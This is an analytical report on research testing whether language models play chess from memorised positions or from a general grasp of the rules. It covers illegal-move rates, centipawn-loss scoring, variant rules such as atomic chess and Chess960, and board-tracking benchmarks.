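Language models choose worse moves, and more illegal ones, as positions become less like those in recorded games. Matching familiar coordinates would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the unfamiliar positions were harder. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) provide the main evidence in *Trapped in the past?*, which they posted in January 2026 and revised in November. In January they concluded that current models do not learn "an accurate representation of the chess world". In the revision they claim only an association between familiarity and performance, and they rely mainly on illegal moves as evidence.

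### Three sets of 500 positions

The *familiar* positions come from the opening. Each occurs at least 1,000 times in the Lichess masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games played since 1952 by players rated 2,200 or higher.

For the *random-play* positions, the researchers started from the normal setup, played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that appeared in the database. The remaining positions still have nearly all their pieces and many ordinary features, such as typical pawn arrangements.

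The *scattered* positions have ten pieces per side on random squares. This number is based on 50 simulated games in which Stockfish played one of its three best moves each time. The positions from those games that were missing from the database had about 20 pieces on average.

The database stands in for the models' training data, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what that data contains. It is a reasonable substitute for this purpose because a common opening position appears in many books and game collections, while a particular board with 20 scattered pieces almost certainly appears in none.

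Each model received a FEN and had to give the best move in two notations, followed by a justification of up to three sentences. Because the move came first, a model without a separate reasoning stage had to write it before writing anything about the position. The January version covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, with GPT-5 run at both minimal and moderate reasoning effort. The revision added Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

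### How the study scores a move

Pleiss and colleagues grade moves by centipawn loss:

loss = max(0, evaluation before the move − evaluation after it)

Both evaluations come from Stockfish and are from the mover's side. The researchers treat a move that loses less than 10 cp as equal to the engine's choice, and one that loses well above 100 cp as a blunder. They cap the loss at 1,000 cp and assign this maximum to moves that allow a forced checkmate. They assign the same loss to illegal moves, reasoning that an illegal move forfeits the game.

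The baselines at the two ends of the scale are random legal moves and Leela Chess Zero with two seconds per move.

The researchers call the difference between a model's average loss on unfamiliar and familiar positions its *generalisation gap*. They take a small gap as a sign of *fluid intelligence*, a term from psychology for solving new problems without relying on remembered solutions. This interpretation requires that play of the same quality produce about the same average loss on both kinds of position. A player who picked legal moves at random would not be using memory, but would still show a gap if bad moves led to larger losses in unfamiliar positions.

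### Results for the GPT models

The revision gives the following shares of illegal moves. They come from the notation that names the starting and landing squares, such as e2e4.

| Model | Familiar | Random play | Scattered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

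Models also had to give the move in the standard notation used in PGN. When the researchers scored only that notation in January, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave legal moves in 66.2% of all positions, compared with an average of 70.3% in the table above. Some of the "illegal" moves in standard notation may therefore have been legal moves written incorrectly, but the pattern across the three sets is the same.

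Pleiss and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 also followed the rules less reliably as positions became less familiar. Claude's result on scattered positions is hard to interpret because a 1,024-token limit cut off 40% of its answers there.

GPT-5 with moderate reasoning is an exception to the steady decline. It made no illegal moves in 500 random-play positions, so its true error rate on such boards is probably below 1%. It can't have memorised the answers to these positions. It might have used small templates for parts of the board, but they would have had to work in hundreds of new combinations.

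But not all of its moves were good. The next table gives the average loss in centipawns (cp), first counting each illegal move as a loss of 1,000 cp and then counting only legal moves.

| Model | Familiar | Random play | Scattered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 648 / 54 | 893 / 394 | 989 / 749 |
| GPT-4o | 175 / 36 | 514 / 325 | 849 / 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 / 26 | 441 / 292 | 838 / 537 |
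| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 / 9 | 70 / 70 | 287 / 186 |

Even with moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost over seven times as much on random-play positions as on familiar ones. When only legal moves were counted, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better than GPT-4o on scattered positions, but somewhat better on the other two sets.

### What the penalty does to the averages

In January, Pleiss and colleagues wrote that every model played worse than random legal moves on every set, except for GPT-5 on familiar positions. That comparison did not include GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. The penalty for illegal moves explains much of the result, so it does not necessarily mean that most of the models knew nothing about chess.

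GPT-4o did worse than random play in familiar positions because of its illegal moves. Its legal moves there lost 36 cp on average. Random legal moves must have lost about 105 cp, since GPT-5's legal moves lost about 26 cp and the researchers put its advantage over random play at a factor of about four. GPT-4o's legal moves therefore lost about a third as much as random ones. But 14.4% of its moves were illegal, and counting each as a 1,000 cp loss raised its average to 175 cp. An illegal-move rate of just over 7% would have been enough to put it behind random play, which uses only legal moves.

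A few errors can also make up most of a low average loss. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made 15 illegal moves in the 500 familiar positions, and the penalty for them accounts for more than half of its average loss of 56 cp. On scattered positions, the penalty for illegal moves accounts for more than three-quarters of its average loss of 838 cp.

Leaving out illegal moves creates a different problem, because each model is then scored only on the positions where it found a legal move. On scattered boards, that left 438 positions for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, 175 with minimal reasoning and 21 for GPT-3.5. The January analysis divided each model's average by the random player's average for the whole set and found that, without added reasoning, none of the three models beat random play on scattered positions. A fairer test would have scored the random player on the same positions as each model.

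The January result still suggests that the scattered boards were much harder. Random moves lost about 105 centipawns in familiar positions. If GPT-5's legal moves on scattered boards were about as good as random ones, as the researchers concluded, random moves there must have lost several hundred. Even a player with no memory would therefore have a large generalisation gap.

### The gain from reasoning

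Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 83% on familiar positions, 84% on random-play positions and 66% on scattered ones. The model also used more tokens on less familiar positions. In January, Pleiss and colleagues divided the improvement by the number of tokens and concluded that reasoning mostly amplifies what a model already knows.

That conclusion depends on how they measured improvement, which was to divide the old loss by the new loss and subtract 1. On this scale, a drop from 50 to 10 centipawns is a 400% improvement, while a drop from 900 to 300 is a 200% improvement, even though it saves 15 times as many centipawns. The last column below instead shows the centipawns saved, calculated from the revision's averages with illegal moves included.

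| Set | Average tokens | Relative gain per 1,000 tokens | Centipawns saved per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 3,426 | 99% | 13 |
| Random play | 11,800 | 49% | 31 |
| Scattered | 16,953 | 11% | 33 |

Reasoning helped on every set of positions, but the data don't establish that it helped least on the least familiar ones, because the result depends on the measure. A token of reasoning helped about nine times as much on familiar positions as on scattered ones by the relative measure, but less than half as much by the absolute measure. The relative measure gives a lot of weight to small improvements when the loss is already close to zero, while the absolute measure gives a lot of weight to every illegal move avoided.

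The January version also projected that improvement on scattered positions would fall to about 2% per model generation within two generations. The researchers warned that the projection was based on only two transitions, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The 66% reduction from reasoning within GPT-5 is a good reason to doubt it, at least for models that reason.

### The argument from illegal moves

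Pleiss and colleagues accept that people, too, may find it harder to choose a good move on an unfamiliar board. They did not test human players on their positions, so they describe the move-quality results as consistent with unfamiliar positions simply being harder.

They regard illegal moves as different because the rules are the same in every position, and checking a move against them requires no strategy or familiar patterns. Someone who knows the rules should need more time on an unfamiliar board but shouldn't break the rules more often. In this report's terms, a legal move requires the model to read the board and apply the rules, and a good move also requires judgement. An increase in illegal moves would therefore point to a problem with reading the board or applying the rules.

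Pleiss and colleagues cite evidence about people from Reingold and Sheridan (2023), *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*. 18 experts and 24 novices looked at six miniature boards and had to find the one where two pieces attacked the king at once. The boards showed either normal chess symbols or unfamiliar letters. According to Pleiss and colleagues, the letters slowed the players down, but error rates stayed below 1% for both groups.

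This experiment only weakly supports the argument. Each board had 16 squares and three pieces, and a person who never misses an attack there might still miss one among 20 pieces. The players also had to recognise an attack, not choose a legal move. Finally, the experiment changed how the pieces looked, whereas the scattered positions change where they stand.

### Why legal moves can be harder to find

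The share of plausible moves that are legal can vary between positions even if the rules don't change. In the earlier ending, White has a king on d2 and a rook on d1, and Black has a king on d5. If Black also has a rook on h8 and it is White's turn, White's king and rook can each go to seven squares, and all 14 moves are legal.

If the black rook is on h2 instead, it checks White's king along the second rank, and White must respond immediately. The white rook cannot capture the black rook or block its path, so the king must leave the second rank, and only five of the 14 moves are legal. A player who knew how every piece moved but ignored check would never make an illegal move in the first position but would usually make one in the second.

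The side to move was in check in 54.0% of the scattered positions, compared with 3.4% of the random-play positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. The revision reports that positions with a check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the models' illegal moves on scattered boards.

The effect was strongest for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. It made an illegal move in 21.9% of the 270 scattered positions with a check, but in only 0.9% of the other 230, or about two positions. It therefore followed the rules almost perfectly when it was not in check, even on boards unlike anything in a real game. When it was in check, it may have failed to notice attacks from unusual squares, or noticed them and chosen an inadequate reply. The published rates do not distinguish between these possibilities.

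Check doesn't fully explain the rise in illegal moves for the other models. In positions without check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% on random-play positions to 51.7% on scattered ones. The rate also rose for every other model, though for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning the increase came from those two positions.

Pleiss and colleagues have better evidence from comparing familiar positions with random-play ones. Both sets have nearly all the pieces on the board and few checks, and the random-play positions have more legal moves on average (31, compared with 26), which should make a legal move slightly easier to find. But GPT-5's illegal-move rate with minimal reasoning rose from 3.0% on familiar positions to 21.0% on random-play ones. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, since a model can repeat a well-known opening move without working out whether it is legal.

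Models may also do worse on random positions because they misread the FEN. Random play breaks up the rows of pawns and empty squares, which makes the FEN less regular. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the tokenizer may split such strings into unusual tokens, but they argue that a model that needs familiar tokens is also depending on memory. This is a fair point about generalisation, but misreading a FEN is a different fault from relying on templates to judge a position.

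### Material, and positions that hold difficulty fixed

The sets also differ in material. In familiar positions, each side has pieces worth about 39 pawns, with almost no variation. In scattered positions, each side has about 25, with a standard deviation of nearly five. If the two totals vary independently, one side typically starts about five pawns ahead, the value of a rook.

Large advantages distort centipawn loss. A move that reduces an advantage from 1,500 to 1,100 cp counts as a 400 cp loss, although the position is still easily winning. Pleiss and colleagues recognise that unequal material can inflate or deflate the losses but expect the effects to average out over 500 positions. If mistakes tend to produce larger losses on scattered boards, however, averaging won't remove that bias, no matter how many positions are sampled.

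They also argue that no better control is possible with existing commercial models. In their view, a position outside the record of human games must be structurally unusual, so researchers can't build unfamiliar positions that otherwise match familiar ones. A better control would require altering the training data, which is feasible only for small models that researchers train themselves.

Mirrored positions are a counterexample. Reflecting the position after 1. e4 e5 left to right moves White's king from e1 to d1, the queen from d1 to e1 and the two advanced pawns from the e-file to the d-file. Masters almost never reach the resulting position, but its pieces have the same relations to one another as in the original. Without castling rights, both positions have the same material, number of legal moves and value.

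Researchers could mirror all 500 familiar positions in this way and compare the illegal-move rates. The chess problem would be identical, so any reliable increase would have to come from the unfamiliar squares or the altered text. The mirrored pairs that Hu and colleagues tested also keep the chess problem identical, but the models in that study gave evaluations, not moves. A mirrored opening is also less strange than a scattered board, so a model that handled mirrored openings well might still fail on stranger positions.

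### Evidence from models trained on chess

The revision acknowledges an independent reproducibility check of an earlier version, but no other team appears to have published a replication with general models. The closest experiments use models trained specifically on chess. Researchers control the training data for these models, so they can know which positions are new.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model to predict Stockfish's move from a FEN, using more than 500 million positions from Lichess games. Before training, they removed every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one where White has three queens or where one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour.

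The model made only legal moves on 1,000 ordinary test positions. On the kinds of boards that had been removed, 97.2% of its moves were legal when one side had extra pieces and 97.6% when the bishops shared a square colour. On the most extreme boards, which gave White two to four rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone king, 90.2% of its moves were legal. It found Stockfish's first choice on only 2.0% of these boards and one of Stockfish's top ten moves on 13.8%. Many moves are good with so many knights, so matching Stockfish's first choice is a harsh test, but the model evidently retained the rules much better than its skill.

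This counts against the suggestion in the January version of *Trapped in the past?* that the architecture itself prevents models from handling new positions, because the model that Mészáros and colleagues trained uses the same general type of network as a language model. However, on the extreme boards White was always to move and Black had only a king, so the model never had to escape from check, the situation that caused GPT-5 the most trouble.

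*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) found a much larger effect of training data in models with 25 million parameters. A model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions gave legal moves in 98.5% of positions from new checkmate puzzles. For a model trained on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish, only 28.3% of moves in the same puzzles were legal. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of positions in the training data.

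The amount of data is at least as good an explanation. The puzzle model was trained on about 240 times as many different positions, while the other model must have been trained on each of its positions thousands of times, which encourages memorisation. Training both models on the same number of positions would separate the two causes. The result still shows that a model can learn to produce chess moves in the right format without learning rules that carry over to a different kind of position.

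## Performance when the rules or starting position change

Researchers can also make chess unfamiliar by keeping the notation but changing a rule or the pieces' starting squares. This works as a test only when the correct answer differs from the one in ordinary chess. In many positions the best move is the same in both games, so a model could answer correctly without taking the change into account.

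When a rule changes, the model also has to understand the new instruction before it can follow it. A good test needs a control question that checks that understanding separately.

### Openings with knights and bishops exchanged

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 11 tasks, including addition in base 9 instead of base 10. When prompted to think step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9.

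For chess, the researchers swapped each side's knights and bishops, so that White's knights start on c1 and f1 and White's bishops on b1 and g1. The models had to say whether an opening of four moves, two by each side, was legal. Each setup had 400 openings. According to the researchers, 200 were legal only in ordinary chess and 200 only in the swapped setup.

One opening, `1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5`, is legal in ordinary chess because the pawn moves open a diagonal for a bishop on each side. In the exchanged setup, Be2 is illegal because White's bishops are still blocked by their own pawns. The move `1. Ng3` is legal only in the exchanged setup, where a knight starts on f1.

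As a control, Wu and colleagues asked the models where the knights and bishops start. The table gives the scores with the step-by-step prompt.

| Model | Openings, ordinary setup | Openings, exchanged setup | Control question, exchanged setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.2% | 48.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | 60.2% | 50.4% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | 48.5% | 51.2% | 23.3% |

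GPT-4 always identified the starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly, but it judged openings from the changed setup barely better than chance. Random guessing on 400 openings gives a score between 45% and 55% about 19 times out of 20. GPT-3.5 and Claude fell to the same level from lower scores in ordinary chess. Google's PaLM 2 scored at chance even in ordinary chess and usually answered the control question about starting squares incorrectly, so its scores don't show how changed rules affect it.

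If the openings were as the researchers describe them, a model that relied on coordinate templates would have ignored the change and been wrong about every opening. It would have scored close to 0%, but the actual score was near 50%.

However, the one exchanged-setup opening that Wu and colleagues print, `1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5`, doesn't fit their description. The `f` means that the knight comes from the f-file. In ordinary chess no knight starts on that file, and in the exchanged setup a knight on f1 can't reach e2, so the opening is illegal in both games. If the other illegal openings were like this one, a model that applied the ordinary rules would have answered "no" to all 400 and scored 50%. Without the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 scored exactly 50.0%, as it would have by giving the same answer every time. The researchers released the models' responses, so anyone could check how GPT-4 answered.

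Across most of Wu and colleagues' tasks, models that did better under the usual conditions also did better under the changed ones. This suggests that some of the skill carries over, and the researchers don't claim that models only recite. They also accept that a changed task may be harder in itself. In base 9, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so a low score without examples can understate a model's ability. They didn't try worked examples in chess. The models date from the first half of 2023, and their chess scores are now mainly of historical interest.

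### A reply from research on analogies

A model can also fail a changed task because the change requires an unrelated skill. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made this argument about letter-string analogies in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, but they did not test chess.

In a simple problem of this kind, `a b c d` becomes `a b c e`, and the solver has to change `i j k l` in the same way. Other researchers had found that GPT models did worse when the problems used a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, then `x y l k` becomes `x y l w`, and `b f z t` should become `b f z n`.

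Solving this requires finding each letter's place in the shuffled list, and language models often count badly. Webb and colleagues therefore let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to look up the positions of letters. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as the 196 people who took the same kind of test. Without code, it did clearly worse, but it also had to reply with the answer alone, so some of the improvement may have come from being able to write out its reasoning.

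The same objection applies to chess tests that use FEN, where locating a piece means counting empty squares. It is less convincing for the openings in Wu and colleagues' test. The notation for those moves gives the square where each piece lands, and GPT-4 performed at chance even when it could write out its reasoning. The extra difficulty would be keeping an altered starting board in mind while updating it, which is much closer to the ability the test is supposed to measure.

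### Atomic chess

In atomic chess, every capture causes an explosion. Under the rules used on Lichess, the explosion removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and everything on the surrounding squares except pawns. A player whose king explodes loses. FENs and moves are written as in ordinary chess.

Co and Konuganti (2026), in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, took 100 positions from ordinary games on Lichess and 100 from atomic games. They selected positions in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. The following position is an invented illustration, not one of theirs:

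`6k1/6pp/1b2q3/8/3N4/6R1/5PPP/6K1 w - - 0 1`

White has a king on g1, a rook on g3, a knight on d4 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on e6, a bishop on b6 and pawns on g7 and h7. It is White's move.

In ordinary chess, White should take the queen with the knight because Black can't recapture. Black's bishop could then take the pawn on f2 with check, but White's king would take the bishop.

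In atomic chess, taking the queen on e6 loses because the explosion also removes the knight, which was blocking the diagonal from b6 to f2. Black's bishop can then take the pawn on f2, and that explosion destroys White's king on g1. White should instead have taken the pawn on g7 with the rook, which would have destroyed Black's king and won immediately. In ordinary chess, that move would needlessly give up the rook for a pawn.

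Co and Konuganti had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose moves in the same positions under both sets of rules. They measured how much each move reduced the mover's chance of winning. On average, the reduction was between 2.1 and 4.6 times as large under atomic rules. More reasoning made the reduction smaller, but it remained larger under atomic rules.

The models' performance collapsed when the researchers removed the stated rule from the prompt, so the models were making some use of it. In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti conclude that models can partly use an explicit rule but often fail to base their moves on it.

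The ratios describe a worst case because the researchers chose positions where habits from ordinary chess lead to serious mistakes. The effect was hidden in comparisons that did not select positions this way. Mistakes may also do more damage in atomic chess, since a single capture near a king can end the game. If so, even random legal moves would lose more winning chances under atomic rules, just as they appear to lose more centipawns on scattered boards. Scoring random moves under both sets of rules would show how much of the ratio comes from the rules rather than the models.

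In their written reasoning, the models sometimes worked out that a move was bad under atomic rules and then played it anyway. Co and Konuganti call this *unpropagated refutation*. In the position above, a model would do this if it wrote that taking the queen exposes f2 and loses the king, and then took the queen. Their paper, *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, reports that models made this error even though the prompt contained the exact rule. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, another paper on the same experiment, identifies it as the most common way the models failed to combine the steps of their analysis.

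A model that makes this mistake has read the relevant part of the board correctly and applied the rule to it, but fails when it chooses a move. Co and Konuganti attribute the failure to memorising a way of playing rather than particular positions. Taking an undefended queen, for example, is a good habit whatever square the queen is on, so memorising it is different from memorising a coordinate template. However, their evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced the move.

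### Chess960 and Horde

General models can read a new rule in the prompt, but the model that Mészáros and colleagues trained on ordinary chess takes only a FEN as input, so it can't be told that the rules have changed. Testing it on variants therefore shows how well its training carries over to another game, not whether it can follow an instruction.

The researchers used two variants, Chess960 and Horde. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, with Black's arrangement matching White's. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible setups. Apart from castling, the rules are standard. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece.

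The model played 500 games of each kind against five weakened versions of Stockfish, except in Horde, where it played five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants. It also played against people and programs on Lichess.

| Game | Legal moves | Place among the six players | Share of Lichess players rated below it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 48.5% |
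| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 8.4% |

The shares of legal moves are high, but the errors add up over a game. If the errors were independent, a player making 40 moves would make at least one illegal move in about 3% of ordinary games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested single moves from the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 setups, and 96.45% of them were legal. This is limited evidence that the model can handle new positions, because the pawns start on their usual squares and a program that always played e2 to e4 would score 100%. The model's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. The researchers note that neither the model nor Stockfish advances a pawn by only one square at the start, which leaves 12 moves. A random choice from those 12 would be in the top ten about 83% of the time, only slightly less often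 than the model's move.

The full games are better evidence that the model plays worse in Chess960. Its rating relative to each of the five Stockfish versions was about 220 to 250 points lower than in ordinary chess. On the usual rating scale, a player rated that far below an opponent should score about 20%, compared with 50% against an equal. Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in these games, so the model's unfamiliarity with the openings can't be the whole reason for the drop.

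On Lichess, the model did almost as well in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players lose some of their advantage in Chess960 because they rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. This explanation fits the memory experiments, where mirrored boards lowered even the masters' scores. But the researchers couldn't control who played against the model on Lichess, so the two groups of opponents may have differed.

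The paper says the model won 31 of 250 Horde games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, but the second number is wrong. The paper's results table shows that opponents won 205 of the games in which the model played Black. There were practically no draws, so the model must have won about 45, and 76 is its total for both colours. The paper presents the 76 wins as a sign that the model could adapt to a new objective. The corrected number is little evidence of this, since Black has a slight advantage in Horde anyway and capturing pieces is also a good habit in ordinary chess.

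### Why legal moves carry over better than good ones

*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the 2026 version of the study, describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited. One reason is that most of what makes a move legal is local. Whether a knight can move from d4 to e6 depends on those two squares and on whether the move would leave its own king in check, so the other pieces usually don't matter. During training, the model chose moves for knights on every part of the board in hundreds of millions of positions. Even on a board with 15 knights, each one moves the way the model has learned, and the model needs to find only one legal move.

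The best move depends on how all the pieces interact and on what the opponent can do next. Moving a distant bishop by one square can turn a winning capture into a blunder. The model picks a move without searching through possible replies, so it has to evaluate these interactions using patterns from its training positions. Those patterns become less reliable when the mix of pieces changes.

Illegal moves were more likely when legality depended on pieces further away. Mészáros and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 puzzles with the kind of promoted material that its training data lacked. It made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces. The attacker in a pin may be on the other side of the board. A pin appeared in 342 of the positions, so the model usually took the attacker into account.

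The legality test is also the less demanding of the two. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and any of them counts as a success. A player who picked legal moves at random would get a perfect legality score but lose nearly every game.

The model chose moves almost as well on the same puzzles, finding Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. In positions from games where one side had extra pieces after a promotion, it found Stockfish's first choice 30.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% in ordinary positions. This lower figure probably exaggerates how much worse the model played, because puzzles have one move that is clearly best, whereas a player with an extra queen may have several winning moves. The loss in winning chances, which Co and Konuganti used for atomic chess, would be a fairer measure.

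High average legality can also hide irregularities in what a model has learned. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used adversarial sequences of moves to provoke errors in models trained on chess. The 24 Llama-type models showed a strong bias towards sequences of 150 moves, a length unrelated to how the pieces move. This suggests that these models had learned irrelevant patterns along with the rules.

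It is also uncertain how far the results of Mészáros and colleagues apply to general models. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) raises this objection because their model is relatively small and learned from labelled examples. Chess makes up a much smaller share of a general model's training data, but a general model can read a rule and reason about it before it moves.

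### What a changed rule can show about the board

Changing the rules mainly tests whether a model can use a board state flexibly. The atomic-chess mistakes show that a model can read the board correctly and still fail, so a poor result is weak evidence against a robust encoding.

A good result in atomic chess would be stronger evidence that a model encodes the board. To reject the queen capture, the model has to account for the knight blocking the bishop's diagonal and for f2 being next to its own king, while patterns from standard chess favor the capture. But people play atomic chess online, and a general model may have learned some of its typical patterns from recorded games. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic, where GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. A newly invented rule would reduce this problem.

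Two additions to the atomic chess test would better show whether a model encodes the board. Researchers could ask which pieces remain after a capture, which requires the model to read the board and apply the explosion rule but involves no strategy. They could also mirror each position left to right. If neither side has castling rights, this doesn't change the position's value, because explosions work the same way in every direction. If a model blundered equally often on the original and mirrored boards, the likely cause would be a general habit from ordinary chess. If it did clearly worse on the mirrored boards, the names of the squares would also be affecting its play.

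## Tracking the board in questions and complete games

A game record lists moves but not positions, so to continue one sensibly after dozens of moves, a model has to work out where the pieces stand. Researchers can test this by asking the model about the board, or by having it play and checking for illegal moves. Full-game tests often give the model the current position before each move, so it has to read the board but doesn't have to keep track of it.

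### Stopping in the middle of a move

Toshniwal and colleagues introduced a simple way to question a model about the board. They trained small language models from scratch on nothing but moves, each written as a starting square and a landing square. If the text stops halfway through a move, the model's next token has to be a landing square. Their example is:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`

White has a bishop on f1 and has moved the pawn from e2, so the bishop can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model predicts g1, it may not represent the piece as a bishop, because bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may not account for White's own pawn there.

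This prompt would be a weak test, since bishops go from f1 to b5 or c4 in very many games. The researchers took their test prompts from positions after 51 to 100 single moves and used only game beginnings that did not occur in the training data. They also asked about pieces that could legally move but did not move next in the real game.

Asking where a piece can go tests knowledge of the rules as well as tracking. To ask only where a piece stands, Toshniwal and colleagues trained other models on records in which some moves began with the piece's letter. The prompt above could then end in `N` instead of `f1`, and the right answers would be f3 and b1, where White's knights stand. The earlier moves had no letters, so the model had to follow the knights from square to square.

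The table gives the share of prompts for which the model's first choice was correct.

| Games in training | Landing square, piece that moved next | Landing square, any movable piece | Current square, piece that moved next | Current square, any movable piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

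The models trained on 200,000 games almost always located the pieces correctly, in positions they could not have memorised whole. Late in a game, when the pieces have spread out, a list of each piece's usual squares would not get close to 99.6% accuracy.

Landing squares were harder, especially for pieces that did not move next. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that the training games contain purposeful moves, and a piece that stays put often has none to make. How well the models followed the rules therefore depended partly on what people usually play. Landing squares may also be harder because they depend on more of the board. A model might correctly place a rook on a1 but lose track of the pawn that blocks it.

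One experiment suggests that the models normally worked out the current position at least partly by going back to old moves. A program that stores the board and updates it after each move needs only the last position and the new move. But when a model could look back directly at no more than 50 tokens, or 25 single moves, its accuracy on landing squares fell from 74.0% to 69.5% with the smallest training set and from 97.7% to 95.8% with the largest.

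The test and training games came from the same collection of ordinary chess games, so these numbers don't show how well the models would track unusual ones.

### Direct questions about a position

Researchers can question general models in plain words. Wen and colleagues released their ChessQA test in October 2025 with questions in five categories.

| Category | Questions | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
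| Structural | 1,100 | List pieces, attacked squares or legal moves, or give the position after some moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Find pins, forks and similar patterns |
| Short tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a puzzle's solution |
| Position judgement | 500 | Choose Stockfish's evaluation from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose the human comment that fits the position |

The structural questions are the ones relevant to board tracking. Most of the 11 tasks supply a FEN and ask what is on the board or what can move. Three supply a FEN and up to 15 single moves, and ask for the resulting FEN. Scoring is strict, so a model that lists 29 of 30 legal moves gets no credit.

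With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 answered 97% of the structural questions correctly but only 40% of the position-judgement questions, where guessing would score 20%.

The overall scores of three models show how much depended on reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.6% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7% | 51.8% |

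Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%, both with reasoning. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, which don't have a reasoning mode, scored 17% and 9%. Short tactics were the hardest category, with an average of 17.4%. A separate test by the research organisation Epoch AI (2025) gives models chess puzzles as FENs. The best score was below 40% in December 2025.

GPT-5's 97% result shows that, with reasoning, it could work out an ordinary board in writing. It produced an average of 9,142 tokens per question, enough to write out all 64 squares many times, so it need not have had the whole board in its activations when it started to answer. The positions came from Lichess, so they had the usual orientation and mostly familiar arrangements.

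### Complete games with the board on request

In *LLM CHESS*, the model starts a new conversation for every move and has no record of the earlier ones. It can request a diagram of the board, request a list of the legal moves, or make a move. It loses the game if it gives three invalid replies in a row or takes ten conversation turns without moving.

The model never has to update the board in this setup. It doesn't have to read the board to play legally, because it can copy a move from the list, so illegal moves are mostly failures to follow instructions.

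The researchers first had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Models with reasoning won 45.4% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for models without it. Failures to follow the instructions ended 24.4% of the games for models with reasoning and 71.9% for models without it. GPT-4o had no such failures, but it drew 27 of its 30 games and won only one. Its games lasted 195 single moves on average, close to the limit of 200, so it presumably kept making legal moves but could rarely checkmate even a random opponent.

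The best models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. Its weakest setting has a rating of about 250 on the scale of the website Chess.com, and each step up adds about 125 points. The researchers calculated the models' ratings with the Elo system, in which the expected score of a player rated R against an opponent rated Rᵢ is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The model's rating is the value at which its expected scores add up to its actual score. A player rated 200 points below the opponent is expected to score 0.24 points per game, so a model that scored 24% against an engine rated 750 would be rated 550.

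OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, reached the highest rating, 758, which the researchers describe as slightly above the average human player's and far below a master's.

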